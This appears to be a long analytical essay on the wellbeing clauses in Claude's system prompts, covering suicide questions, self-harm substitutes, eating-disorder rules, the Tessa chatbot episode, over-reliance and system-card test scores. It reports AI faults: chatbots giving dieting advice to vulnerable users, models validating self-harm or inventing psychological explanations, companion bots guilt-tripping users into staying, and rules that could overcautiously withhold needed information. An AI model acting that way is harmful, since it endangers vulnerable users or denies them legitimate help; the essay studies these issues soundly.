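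On the other hand, some people tell a chatbot things they haven't told anybody else. For them, a direct question might be the first sign that they can talk about suicide openly. Claude also has only text to go on, so it may be unable to tell a figure of speech from a serious intention without asking.

The evidence supports stopping Claude from estimating anyone's risk. It gives little support for stopping Claude from asking one plain question while offering a helpline number, although in these studies humans asked the questions, often with help available afterwards. The Opus wording doesn't clearly distinguish estimating risk from asking such a question. A model could reasonably take "safety assessment questions" to mean only a clinical checklist, or to include "Are you thinking about suicide?" The Fable 5.1 prompt leaves the matter to training.

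### Substitutes based on strong sensations

Self-help leaflets have long recommended harmless but intense sensations as a substitute for self-harm. The sensation is meant to weaken the urge until it passes. Anthropic objects that the person keeps practising the same habit of responding to distress with a physical shock.

The best-known clinical counterexample is dialectical behaviour therapy, which the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for people who are often suicidal. Its crisis skills include using cold to calm the body quickly. Linehan and colleagues (2006) compared a year of this therapy with treatment by other experts in a trial of 101 women. Over two years, the women who received dialectical behaviour therapy were about half as likely to attempt suicide. The trial tested the complete treatment, including weekly therapy and telephone coaching, so it can't show whether the cold technique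 helped.

There is little research on substitutes for self-harm. Ruth Wadman and colleagues asked young people who had self-harmed about them, and one reply became the title of their 2020 paper, *"These things don't work"*. If a substitute fails, there is reason to suggest something else, but the failure doesn't show that the substitute reinforces self-harm. Anthropic states this reinforcement as fact, but it is better described as a plausible theory.

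The clause also treats different techniques alike. Copying the look of an injury keeps a person's attention on injury, but a skill meant to slow the heart rate need not relate to injury. The wider rule for Fable 5 forbids both, though its stated reason fits the first kind much better than the second.

Still, Claude is badly placed to recommend these techniques. Unlike a therapist, it usually can't find out whether someone has a heart condition or an eating disorder that would make a technique unsafe, or notice the next week that they are using it more and more harshly. It can also suggest many alternatives, such as slow breathing, a walk, or calling a friend and staying on the line until the urge passes.

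The harder case is a user whose therapist has already taught them one of these skills, and who might write at two in the morning that they can't remember the steps. Claude wouldn't be suggesting the technique, but a cautious model might still refuse to help or say that the technique reinforces self-harm. That could undermine the therapist's plan just when the user is trying to follow it. Claude could encourage the user to follow the plan they made with their therapist, and to call the therapist's out-of-hours number if there is one.

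### Naming methods in a safety plan

*Suicide prevention strategies revisited* (2016), Gil Zalsman and colleagues' review of ten years of research, found that restricting access to lethal means is among the best-supported ways to prevent suicide. Suicidal crises are often short, and many people who can't get the means they planned to use don't look for another.

The final step of a safety plan is to limit the patient's access to means of suicide. In the version designed by the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, the patient first lists warning signs, things they can do alone, people and places that provide distraction, people they can ask for help, and professional services. The clinician then asks what the patient has thought of using, and the two agree on how to put it out of reach. Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 patients who had come to emergency departments after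 suicidal behaviour or with suicidal thoughts. Those who made a plan and received follow-up calls had 45 per cent fewer episodes of suicidal behaviour over six months than those who received usual care. The hospitals weren't chosen at random, and the calls may explain some of the difference.

Clinicians name the method because the advice depends on it. Anthropic's worry about triggering people is closer to the findings of research on news coverage. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) found that suicides rose by about 13 per cent after reports of a celebrity's suicide, and that deaths by the same method rose by about 30 per cent when the reports named it. But publicity about a famous person's death is very different from a private conversation about keeping someone safe, so the figures don't show that such conversations are dangerous.

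Under the Opus rules, Claude can't ask which methods the person has considered, so it would have to guess. A list of everything to remove from a home is also a list of methods. It could suggest one the user hadn't thought of, and people could get it by pretending to plan for their safety. Leaving the list out is sensible for these reasons, whether or not the words themselves trigger anyone.

Claude can still help with almost all of the safety plan. For the last step, it could write, "If there is anything nearby that you've thought about using to hurt yourself, could you ask someone to take it away tonight?" The user knows what this refers to. If they have already named the item, Claude can call it "what you mentioned" and suggest that a friend collect it. This follows the rule and is nearly as clear as naming the item.

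The rule is more limiting if safe storage depends on details the user doesn't know. Claude could then refer them to a pharmacist, a doctor or a helpline, who can discuss those details freely. The clause applies only when Claude is talking with the person at risk. If a father asks how to make the house safer for his adult daughter, Claude could tell him specifically what to lock away.

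## Disordered eating

For about a year, eating appeared in the wellbeing clauses only in a list of self-destructive behaviours. Anthropic added more specific rules in 2026. In February it told Claude which eating-disorder helpline to recommend. In April it barred Claude from giving diet and exercise numbers to people who show signs of disordered eating, and in June it told Claude not to invent explanations for why somebody eats as they do.

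Disordered eating is a broader term than eating disorder, covering habits such as restricting (eating far too little), bingeing (eating a large amount with a feeling of lost control) and purging (getting rid of food, for instance by vomiting), whether or not a doctor has diagnosed an eating disorder. Jon Arcelus and colleagues pooled 36 studies in *Mortality rates in patients with anorexia nervosa and other eating disorders* (2011) and found that people with anorexia died at more than five times the expected rate. About one in five of those deaths was a suicide.

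### The ban on numbers

In the Opus 4.7 prompt of 16 April 2026, Anthropic first told Claude to give no precise guidance on nutrition, diet or exercise "anywhere else in the conversation" if a user shows signs of disordered eating. Claude must leave out specific numbers, targets and step-by-step plans, even when they are meant to set healthier goals or point out the dangers, because such details "could trigger or encourage disordered tendencies".

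The older clause didn't clearly cover calorie targets, because a sensible target isn't an unhealthy approach to eating, and a model could easily supply one as helpful advice.

The rule applies when a user shows signs of disordered eating, even if they don't mention a diagnosis or think of themselves as ill. The prompt doesn't list the signs. Vomiting after meals and asking how little a person can eat without fainting are obvious ones. Logging every meal in a spreadsheet is ambiguous, since the person might be ill or might just enjoy keeping records.

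Once the rule applies, it lasts for the rest of the chat, and the user cannot lift it. Otherwise, a model might respond well to a disclosure and then, forty messages later, answer a question about running with a weekly distance and the calories it burns. The rule presumably does not carry over to a new chat unless the app's memory or past-chat search brings the disclosure back.

Claude can still say that regular meals matter, explain what a dietitian does, help the user write to a doctor, or talk about something else. The word "guidance" probably allows ordinary recipes, since a recipe for a nephew's birthday cake contains weights and steps but doesn't tell the user what they ought to eat. A sensible model would give the recipe and leave out the calories per slice, though a strict reader of "no specific numbers" could disagree.

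Anthropic may have added the rule to correct faults in Opus 4.7. In the Opus 4.8 system card, it reported that Opus 4.8 was less likely than Opus 4.7 to introduce calorie estimates, eating targets or body mass index calculations after a user had disclosed disordered eating. Opus 4.8 was also less likely to give way when a user objected to a refusal, such as a refusal to optimise a severely restricted diet. Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have done both at least occasionally. These faults came up in long conversations. When tested on risky single messages without any system prompt, Opus 4.7 responded harmlessly to about 97 per cent.

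Anthropic has kept the rule for Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, but never added it to the prompt for the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) shows that the company had reworked much of that model's prompt by 9 November, and had added a section on children's medicines, without changing the text on eating. Opus 4.6 may not have the same fault, or nobody may have thought to add the rule to its prompt.

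Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, listed the rule as new and wrote that Anthropic had not previously mentioned disordered eating by name. The exact phrase was new, but the older list already included disordered approaches to eating. He gave no opinion of the rule, and no eating-disorder clinician seems to have commented publicly on its wording.

### An example: a meal plan before a wedding

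Suppose a user asks Claude to plan a week of lunches and dinners to help them lose some weight before their sister's wedding. Nothing in the request suggests disordered eating, so Claude writes the plan, with portion sizes and a daily calorie total. A dozen messages later, the user asks to swap one lunch and adds that they ate too much at work yesterday and made themselves vomit afterwards, as they often do.

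Because the rule now applies, Claude can't suggest a replacement lunch with a portion size, and it can't raise or lower the daily total. Even a higher total, though it might seem kind, would give the user a new target to undercut. Claude also can't cite a safe rate of weight loss as a warning.

The original plan is still on the user's screen, and the prompt doesn't tell Claude what to do about it. Claude could say that it wrote the plan without knowing about the vomiting, and ask the user to put it aside until they have seen a doctor. If Claude says nothing, the user may keep following the kind of numbers the rule forbids.

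Most of the reply can be about the user's health. Claude can explain that frequent vomiting can disturb the body's salt balance and heart rhythm, even in someone who looks well. It can encourage the user to see a doctor soon, and to get urgent help if they faint or have chest pain. It can also name a helpline and offer to draft a message asking for an appointment.

If the user promises to stop being sick as long as Claude fixes the lunch, Claude should decline again. It should also decline if the user asks for a training schedule an hour later, but it can help with a speech for the wedding.

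### The helpline and the Tessa chatbot

As an example of accurate, up-to-date resources, the February instruction directs Claude to send people who need support with an eating disorder to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because "NEDA has been permanently disconnected". NEDA is the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity that ran a helpline from 1999 until closing it in 2023.

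Anthropic puts the end of Opus 4.6's reliable knowledge at May 2025, almost two years after the helpline shut, so the closure was not too recent for the model to know about. The correction was more likely needed because two decades of articles and leaflets recommending the helpline outweighed the news that it had closed. The Opus 5 prompt still contains the correction, although Anthropic says that model's knowledge extends to May 2026.

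The prompt's wording is a little careless. NEDA closed its helpline but continued as a charity, so Claude could wrongly tell a user that the whole organisation has closed. The prompt also omits the Alliance's phone number, so Claude must recall it correctly or tell the user to look it up. The Alliance is American and answers calls on weekdays, so a user in Leeds or one in danger at midnight needs a different service. The general instruction to give accurate resources should cover both cases.

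Kate Wells reported on the closure of NEDA's helpline for NPR in 2023. The helpline heard from nearly 70,000 people a year and had a handful of paid staff and up to 200 volunteers. At the end of March, days after the staff had formed a union, NEDA told them it would close the line. The staff called this retaliation. NEDA cited the growing number of callers in crisis and the legal risk of handling them, and said it would offer people a chatbot called Tessa, among other resources.

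Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues had designed Tessa, a chatbot with prewritten replies, to prevent eating disorders. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports their trial with 700 women at high risk. After six months, the women who had used Tessa worried slightly less about their weight and shape than women on a waiting list.

In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published its advice, which was to count calories, eat fewer than she burned and weigh herself every week. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried it too and got similar advice. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May. Wells reported in *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health* that the company running Tessa had added a generative AI feature in an upgrade, and that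 NEDA said it hadn't known. The women in the trial had used a version without that feature.

Tessa's advice resembled what many weight-loss leaflets tell the general public, but it was dangerous because nearly everybody using NEDA's chatbot was likely to be vulnerable. For the same reason, NEDA could have banned such advice outright. Most people who ask Claude for a meal plan just want a meal plan, which is a good reason for Anthropic's rule to apply only when a user shows signs of disordered eating. Maxwell and Conason were both testing the chatbot, and nobody has established how many other users received the same advice or became ill because of it. Anthropic hasn't said whether the episode influenced its own rule.

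### Explanations the person hasn't offered

In the Fable 5 prompt of June 2026, Anthropic told Claude not to supply "psychological narratives" for why someone restricts, binges or purges, meaning statements that link the person's eating to a relationship, trauma or circumstance they haven't named. Claude can reflect what the person has said and ask what connections they see. Anthropic calls anything beyond that "speculation presented as insight".

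The ban specific to disordered eating probably came from a problem Anthropic reported in May, when it said Opus 4.8 sometimes went beyond what users had shared and constructed a story about the origins of their relationship with food. Anthropic responded with the general ban on speculating about motives, which still appears in its *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026), and said its prompt changes had substantially reduced the problem in the app. It nevertheless gave Fable 5 both bans. Unlike the general ban, the specific one makes no exception for users who ask. Anthropic kept both for Fable 5.1, but the November prompt for Opus 5 has neither.

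In the wedding example, the user has mentioned a sister and a wedding, but hasn't said they feel compared with her. Claude might still tell them that this feeling is why they make themselves sick. If the guess is wrong, the user may feel misunderstood and stop talking, or may believe it and start to resent their sister. Claude could instead ask what had been going on before yesterday's lunch.

Life events are also only part of the cause. Hunna Watson and colleagues (2019) compared the DNA of 16,992 people with anorexia and 55,525 without it, and found eight regions of the genome linked to the illness. In a 2010 position paper, the Academy for Eating Disorders rejected the idea that families are the main cause. Blaming a parent could also do practical harm, because a leading treatment for teenagers with anorexia puts parents in charge of meals.

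Therapists suggest connections that patients haven't made, and some patients find this helpful. But a therapist usually knows the patient's history and can drop the idea the next week if it doesn't fit. If a user asks why people binge, Claude can still describe the research in general terms, as long as it doesn't claim to know which cause applies to that user.

### Evidence that numbers do harm

Ann Haynos and Christina Roberto tested the effect of numbers fairly directly in *The effects of restaurant menu calorie labeling on hypothetical meal choices of females with disordered eating* (2017). They showed 716 women menus with or without calorie counts. When the menus included counts, women with symptoms of anorexia or bulimia chose meals with fewer calories, and women with symptoms of binge-eating disorder chose meals with more. The counts therefore pushed each group further in an unhelpful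 direction. The meals were hypothetical, though, so the study can't show what the women would have eaten.

Cheri Levinson and colleagues (2017) asked 105 people with eating disorders about a popular calorie-counting app. About three-quarters had used it, and 73 per cent of those users thought it had contributed to their illness. They can be wrong about the app's effect, and people who were already getting worse may have been more likely to install it.

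Samantha Hahn and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some of 200 female students to count calories with an app for about a month. Counting calories had no measurable effect on their risk of an eating disorder, but the researchers had excluded women who were already at high risk. The three studies are consistent with a rule that leaves numbers available to most people and withholds them from those who show signs of disordered eating. None of the studies involved a chatbot, and they provide much less support for withholding exercise figures or step-by-step plans.

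### Recovery plans, athletes and medical diets

The ban on plans is harder to defend than the ban on calorie counts because people recovering from eating disorders often follow a plan. In *Cognitive Behavior Therapy and Eating Disorders* (2008), the psychiatrist Christopher Fairburn describes a treatment in which patients eat planned meals and snacks at regular times and write down what they eat. The treatment discourages calorie counting. A clinician who uses it might agree with the ban on calorie counts and still want Claude to help a patient plan the next day's breakfast.

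Anthropic has a good reason to stop Claude from designing such a plan. After severe restriction, eating much more can cause dangerous changes in the body's salts, and doctors use blood tests to watch for them. This reason is weaker if a dietitian has already written the plan and the user only wants help following it. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for children's medicines in the same November prompt for Opus 4.7, where Claude doesn't give a dose from memory but defers to the one a doctor has prescribed. Anthropic could add a similar exception for a dietitian's plan. Claude couldn't check that the plan was real, which may be why the exception doesn't exist.

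Athletes without an eating disorder can trigger the rule. A lightweight rower may weigh food, train twice a day and worry about a heavy dinner before a race, all on a coach's advice. Claude would be wrong to treat every such rower as ill, but it would have some grounds for concern. Jorunn Sundgot-Borgen and Monica Torstveit (2004) found eating disorders in 13.5 per cent of elite Norwegian athletes and 4.6 per cent of a comparison group. Applying the rule by mistake would deny the rower all precise advice for the rest of the chat, so Claude should probably first ask how they feel about food.

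The most serious problem is with medical diets. People with type 1 diabetes count the carbohydrate in a meal to work out how much insulin to take, and a bad estimate can make their blood sugar dangerously low. If one of them mentioned purging, Claude couldn't tell them how much carbohydrate is in a slice of bread if it read the rule literally. Jennifer Jones and colleagues (2000) found that eating disorders were about twice as common in teenage girls with type 1 diabetes as in other girls. Anthropic made an exception for life-saving information in Fable 5's rule on illegal drugs, but wrote no equivalent exception for food.

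## Reliance on Claude and the end of a conversation

Anthropic ended the wellbeing section of the Sonnet 4.6 prompt, dated 17 February 2026, with a paragraph about reliance on Claude. It instructs Claude not to foster "over-reliance on Claude" or try to keep anyone talking. Anthropic used the paragraph again for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 but left it out of the prompts for several other models. In April, Anthropic added a shorter rule to the Opus 4.7 prompt, that Claude lets people leave when they want to, and has kept it more consistently.

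### What the over-reliance paragraph forbids

The paragraph starts by stating that Claude doesn't want to encourage over-reliance or continued engagement, and that it knows people sometimes need encouragement to find other sources of support. Anthropic doesn't define over-reliance. The term arguably covers a student who has Claude write every essay, but the paragraph seems to be about emotional support, since it follows instructions about people in crisis and its specific rules all concern things a sympathetic listener might say.

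Claude "never thanks the person merely for reaching out". Helplines often thank callers this way, which makes sense because a caller may have taken weeks to decide to call. Claude would mostly be complimenting the user for opening an app. The 2025 ban on opening praise wouldn't have covered such thanks. A lonely user might also notice if Claude thanked them every time they confided in it, since friends rarely do that. Because of the word "merely", Claude can still thank someone for a better reason, such as pointing out a mistake.

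Claude also never asks the person to keep talking, encourages them to continue or says it wants them to. Even a polite phrase like "I'd love to hear more" may lead somebody who seldom feels wanted to stay up another hour or feel rude for leaving, although Claude does no work between a user's messages and so isn't waiting for a reply.

This rule can't apply to every question. If Claude needs to know which country a user pays tax in, it has to ask, and the same prompt allows one question per reply. A reasonable test is whether Claude needs the answer to help. "How did your sister take the news?" is harder to classify, because it could be useful or just prolong the chat.

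The last rule is less strict. It says Claude "avoids reiterating its willingness to continue talking", which suggests that saying so once is fine. If Claude ended every reply with "I'm here whenever you need me", it would be promising to be available at any hour, which no friend could match. Claude can't fully keep that promise either, because the app limits how many messages people can send.

Research on companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, suggests that a chatbot's reply to a goodbye can keep people chatting. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps. More than a third of the chatbots' replies used tactics such as guilt or hints about something the user would miss. In experiments, such replies greatly increased how much people chatted after saying goodbye, mainly out of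 curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The study didn't include Claude. It supports the rule against asking people to stay more strongly than the rule against thanking them, because "thank you for reaching out" is much milder than a guilt trip.

It is less clear that longer use makes people lonelier. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, and lonelier people may have chosen to use it more.

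### The rule on ending a conversation

In the April prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic told Claude that when a user is ready to end the conversation, it should not ask them to stay or "try to elicit another turn" (another message from them). Anthropic shortened the sentence for Opus 4.8 in May without changing its meaning, and had given Opus 4.7 the shorter version by 30 October.

Anthropic put this rule in the prompt's refusals section, so anyone who reads only the wellbeing section will miss it. The placement is odd, because a user who says goodnight isn't asking for anything Claude might refuse. Perhaps Anthropic was thinking of users who give up after a refusal.

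The rule applies only when the user signals that they want to stop, while the over-reliance paragraph applies from the first message. The rule also covers indirect ways of keeping the user talking. If a user writes "thanks, that's all I needed" after getting a recipe, Claude shouldn't reply that there is one trick most cooks get wrong and offer to share it. The rule is separate from the tool that lets Claude end an abusive chat.

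A goodbye can be a warning sign. If somebody who has spent an hour describing despair writes "goodbye, and thank you for everything", a polite farewell could be a terrible answer. The rule against asking users to stay has no exception for this. Claude can still say that it is worried and give crisis resources, since urging someone to call a helpline doesn't ask them to stay in the chat. A helpline volunteer would probably also try to keep the person talking. Claude could arguably do that too under the Opus 5 prompt, because Anthropic tells that model to put a distressed person's wellbeing ahead of the task as asked.

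### Which prompts contain each rule

| Published prompt | Over-reliance paragraph | Rule on ending a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | No | No |
| Sonnet 4.6, 17 February 2026 | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.7, 16 April, 30 October and 9 November 2026 | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5, 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026 | No | Yes |
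| Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | No | Yes |

The paragraph is the same in all three prompts that have it, except that after Sonnet 4.6 Anthropic cut "And" from the start of the last sentence.

Sonnet 5 directly succeeded Sonnet 4.6, so its prompt would be a useful comparison, but the dated record doesn't include it or the prompts of the four newest models. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic still uses the paragraph for any of its newest models.

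Two months after Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 a different rule on reliance and left out Sonnet 4.6's paragraph on the subject. This is an exception to the convergence between models' prompts described in an independent analysis, *evolution of claude system prompts*, which also found that Anthropic had made the wellbeing section about five times longer for Sonnet 4.6.

### Why the pattern is uneven

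Anthropic may have written the paragraph to correct habits of particular models. It names phrases as specific as thanking someone for reaching out, which look as though they came from real replies. Anthropic also gave it to Sonnet 4.6 only twelve days after publishing an Opus 4.6 prompt without it, which could mean that only the Sonnet model had the problem. However, the same three habits would then have had to appear in a Sonnet, an Opus and a Fable model but not in Opus 4.7. That is possible, since models from one company share much of their training, but Anthropic may equally have copied the paragraph along with the surrounding text.

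Anthropic used the system prompt to patch Fable 5's regressions on suicide and self-harm, but its statement about them doesn't mention reliance. Anthropic can't have written the paragraph on reliance for Fable 5, because it was in Sonnet 4.6's prompt almost four months earlier.

Training may instead have made the paragraph unnecessary for later models. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells it not to foster engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's interest, and says it can support someone emotionally while caring that they have other support too. A model could learn this in training, without a prompt clause. But Sonnet 4.6 came out after that version and still got the paragraph, so the constitution can't have been enough for every model. The Sonnet 5 system card reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but this is weak evidence here, since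 a model can become less sycophantic and still ask people to stay in the conversation.

A complete change of policy is the least likely explanation, because Anthropic kept the rule on ending conversations in every later prompt in the table, including the November revisions. It would be strange to keep that rule while deciding that holding on to users was acceptable.

A smaller change is more plausible, especially for Fable 5.1. Anthropic kept the rest of Fable 5's wellbeing section and added one sentence on self-harm, so it probably removed this paragraph on purpose. In the same prompt, Anthropic told Claude that it can spread an answer over several messages and say that it has more to add, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against encouraging people to continue. Anthropic also told Fable 5.1 to drop formatting in emotional chats because formatting feels too formal. It may have decided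 that the paragraph also made Claude sound distant, though it hasn't said so.

The evidence from Opus 5 is more ambiguous. When Anthropic restored two missing wellbeing rules to its prompt in October, it didn't add this paragraph. It may have left the paragraph out deliberately, or it may have copied the rules from the Opus 4.7 prompt, which has the same text and never included the paragraph. The Opus 5 prompt also tells Claude to show "genuine curiosity" and ask relevant questions, which would have been hard to reconcile with the paragraph.

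The instruction may also remain in prompt text that Anthropic doesn't publish. Anthropic hasn't publicly explained this paragraph's history. Anthropic's general record of patching somewhat supports the first explanation, and the others are inferences from the texts.

### An example: "you're the only one who listens"

A user moved to a new city for work soon after a break-up. Late one evening, after an hour of messages, they tell Claude that it is the only one who listens to them. Earlier they mentioned a sister they used to ring on Sundays and a colleague who keeps inviting them to a pub quiz. They haven't said anything that suggests they are in danger.

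Claude could thank the user for trusting it, promise to always be there and say it would love to hear more. This would sound kind, but Claude would be flattering the user for confiding in it and accepting that nobody else will listen, although the colleague is evidently trying to. The over-reliance paragraph rules out most of this reply.

The prompts without the paragraph don't call for such a reply, but they do less to prevent it. The instruction to use a warm tone might lead Opus 4.7 to say "I'm glad you told me, and we can talk for as long as you like." Opus 5 would be more likely to ask about the past few months. By late October, Anthropic had also told Opus 5 not to quote or paraphrase users' messages in general, so it would probably avoid repeating the line about listening. Either model could bring up the sister, but neither prompt includes a specific instruction to encourage other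 sources of support.

Under the Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 prompts, a good reply might be: "That sounds like a lonely few months. You mentioned that you and your sister used to talk on Sundays. Could you ring her this week, even for ten minutes?" This responds to what the user said and suggests a particular person to contact. Under the Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 prompts, Claude also shouldn't guess why the calls stopped.

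A much worse way for Claude to follow the same paragraph would be to write that it is an AI, that it can't replace human connection and that the user should consider contacting friends, family or a professional. This reply contains no thanks, invitation to continue or promise of availability, so a tester who looked only for forbidden phrases would pass it. But the user has just said that nobody listens, and could easily read being sent to somebody else as a rejection. They might stop confiding in anyone, or switch to a companion app that sends messages begging them to stay.

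A cold reply would also lose a benefit of talking to a chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that feeling heard was an important reason. These short-term effects don't rule out later dependence, but they suggest that Claude should listen before encouraging the user to talk to someone else.

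The paragraph restricts only warmth about continuing to talk to Claude, so Claude can still be warm about the user's spring, their sister and the quiz. All three prompts that contain the paragraph also ask for a warm tone, and Anthropic tells Sonnet 4.6 that it can be "a calm, stabilizing presence" for someone in crisis. A model could still read this restriction too broadly and avoid affectionate language altogether, especially when the instruction is mostly a list of things it must never do.

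Other people aren't always available, either. Someone who sits up every night with a parent who has dementia may have nobody to ring at three in the morning, so telling them to contact a friend would be useless. Claude could talk with them about whatever is on their mind and mention a carers' group they could try during the day. This would fit the constitution's approach, and it wouldn't violate the paragraph as long as Claude didn't urge them to keep talking.

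In the first conversation, the user eventually writes that they should go to bed. Opus 4.6's February prompt has no rule against Claude replying, "Before you go, what would you say to your sister?" The Sonnet 4.6 paragraph probably forbids that question, and the rule on ending conversations clearly does. Claude could instead say, "Sleep well. I hope she picks up on Sunday."

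## What Anthropic's tests show about the prompts' effect

In Anthropic's tests, the Claude app's system prompt greatly improves how Claude handles long conversations about suicide and self-harm. In June 2026, Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 58 per cent of them without the prompt and in 96 per cent with it. The prompt makes less difference to single messages, most of which recent models already handle well, and it causes them to refuse harmless requests slightly more often. The evidence of its effect on flattery is much weaker, because Anthropic's sycophancy scores mostly reflect a model's training.

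### Running the same test with and without the prompt

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a method that later cards largely repeat. Anthropic runs the same tests on a model twice, once with no system prompt, as might happen when a developer uses the API, and once with a near-final version of the Claude app's prompt. The model's weights are the same in both runs, so most of any difference between the scores should come from the prompt.

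In a single-turn test, the model answers one message. The messages cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages. Some ask for something harmful or suggest that the user is at risk, and Anthropic counts how many replies avoid contributing to the harm. Others are harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and Anthropic measures over-refusal by counting how many of these the model refuses.

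A multi-turn test is a whole conversation. Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user, including what the user wants and how they will try to get it, and a Claude model writes the user's messages. The conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout, under the marking rules for that subject. Some subjects have stricter rules than others, so a 90 per cent pass rate on suicide isn't comparable with the same rate on elections. The policy experts also read transcripts and describe the faults they notice, usually without counting them.

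The two runs can differ in other ways. In the app, Opus 5 always reasons in writing before it answers, while its score without the prompt averages runs with and without this reasoning, so some of its improvement may come from the reasoning. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 always reason first, so this difference doesn't affect their comparisons. Anthropic tested Fable 5 in June with its safety classifiers on. These can pass a message to another model, but they screen for subjects such as cyberattacks and biology, so a conversation about self-harm should rarely trigger them. Mythos 5, which has the same weights without those classifiers, scored 54 per cent without a prompt, close to Fable 5's 58.

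### Suicide and self-harm scores

Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 include the same comparison. The table gives the share of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm in which each model behaved appropriately throughout. The figures for the two oldest models come from the Fable 5 tests.

| Model | Without a system prompt | With the app's prompt |
|---|---|---|
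| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

If the margins are 95 per cent intervals, as in Anthropic's other charts, each Fable score comes from about 50 conversations. Fable 5 would then have passed 29 of them without the prompt and 48 with it. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that size. Sonnet 4.6 gained only 8 points, less than the combined margin of about 12, so its prompt may not have helped.

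The 50 conversations in the suicide test may cover only five scenarios, if Anthropic ran each one ten times as it did with the twelve scenarios in its multi-turn election test. A prompt that works well in those five could fail in others.

Without the system prompt, Fable 5 already replied harmlessly to 99.34 per cent of risky single messages, which left little room for improvement. With the prompt, the rate rose to 99.95 per cent. The multi-turn test is harder because the imaginary user persists and one mistake is enough to fail. It is also closer to the situations for which Anthropic wrote many of the clauses.

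Sonnet 4.6's prompt had the firmest crisis instructions of any published text, yet the model improved least with its prompt. It also had the best score without one, so it had less to gain. But in the multi-turn child-safety test, Anthropic found that it did worse with its prompt, at 85 per cent against 92 without, so longer or firmer instructions evidently don't guarantee better behaviour.

Small differences between the scores mean little. In September, Anthropic changed Fable 5's reported score with the prompt from 96 to 100 per cent but left its score without the prompt at 58. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of its evaluations. It may have rerun only the test with the prompt, perhaps using a revised prompt.

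Training can change these scores just as much. In its December 2025 statement on users' wellbeing, Anthropic reported tests run without the system prompt. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm, Sonnet 4.5 in 78 per cent and Opus 4.1 in 56 per cent. The prompt therefore cannot explain the 30-point difference between the two Opus models.

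Anthropic also gave these models real conversations that had already gone wrong, which users had shared through the app's feedback button. The replies came from older Claude models, but the tested model had to continue as though it had written them. Opus 4.5 recovered 91 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73 per cent and Opus 4.1 36 per cent.

Opus 4.5 therefore did comparatively well without a prompt in the same season that Anthropic wrote its first suicide rules for it. Anthropic revises its tests between releases, so only scores from the same round of testing are safely comparable. Later models may have become much worse, but Fable 5's 58 per cent is not enough to show it. In the June round, Fable 5 scored 12 points below Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, but the margins of error overlap.

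### The faults that prompt changes corrected

Anthropic's policy experts found several faults in the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It suggested substitutes for self-harm more often than earlier models did, and suggested a wider range of them. It was also more likely than Mythos Preview to label the user's distress with a diagnosis, such as depression, that the user hadn't mentioned. Like Mythos Preview, it sometimes agreed that self-harm worked as a way of coping or that avoiding professional help made sense.

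Anthropic changed the app's prompt to address each fault. Claude then suggested substitutes and used undisclosed labels less often. Its tendency to agree with avoiding help was only partly corrected, and its tendency to agree that self-harm works was harder to change through the prompt. Anthropic said it would consider addressing the latter in training.

Anthropic confirmed in September that it had added the new sentence on self-harm to the Fable 5.1 prompt because the new model still had the last fault, a tendency to acknowledge that self-harm can bring relief. With the new prompt, the tendency weakened but didn't disappear.

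Opus 5's replies to people at risk were long and circuitous, which Anthropic thought might overwhelm someone who was struggling. The length also gave the model more chances to go wrong, for example by validating a user's fears about seeking help. Anthropic told the model in the prompt to be concise where appropriate, to avoid naming methods and to remember that it can't diagnose anyone. The experts saw a meaningful reduction in the unwanted behaviour.

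Opus 5 scored 90 per cent in July, before Anthropic restored the limit on reflective listening and the paragraph on suspected crises to its prompt, so the score can't show whether restoring them helped.

In September, Anthropic said the model behind Fable 5.1 was more likely to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, and listed this as an improvement. The Opus prompts ban safety-assessment questions, so unless that ban covers only clinical checklists, Anthropic discourages other models from doing what it praised here.

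The system prompt may contain some clauses that the model no longer needs. Even without a system prompt, the model behind Fable 5.1 didn't promise users that a crisis line would never contact the emergency services, but Anthropic kept the rule against such promises. Anthropic may have kept it as insurance, or may never have tried removing it.

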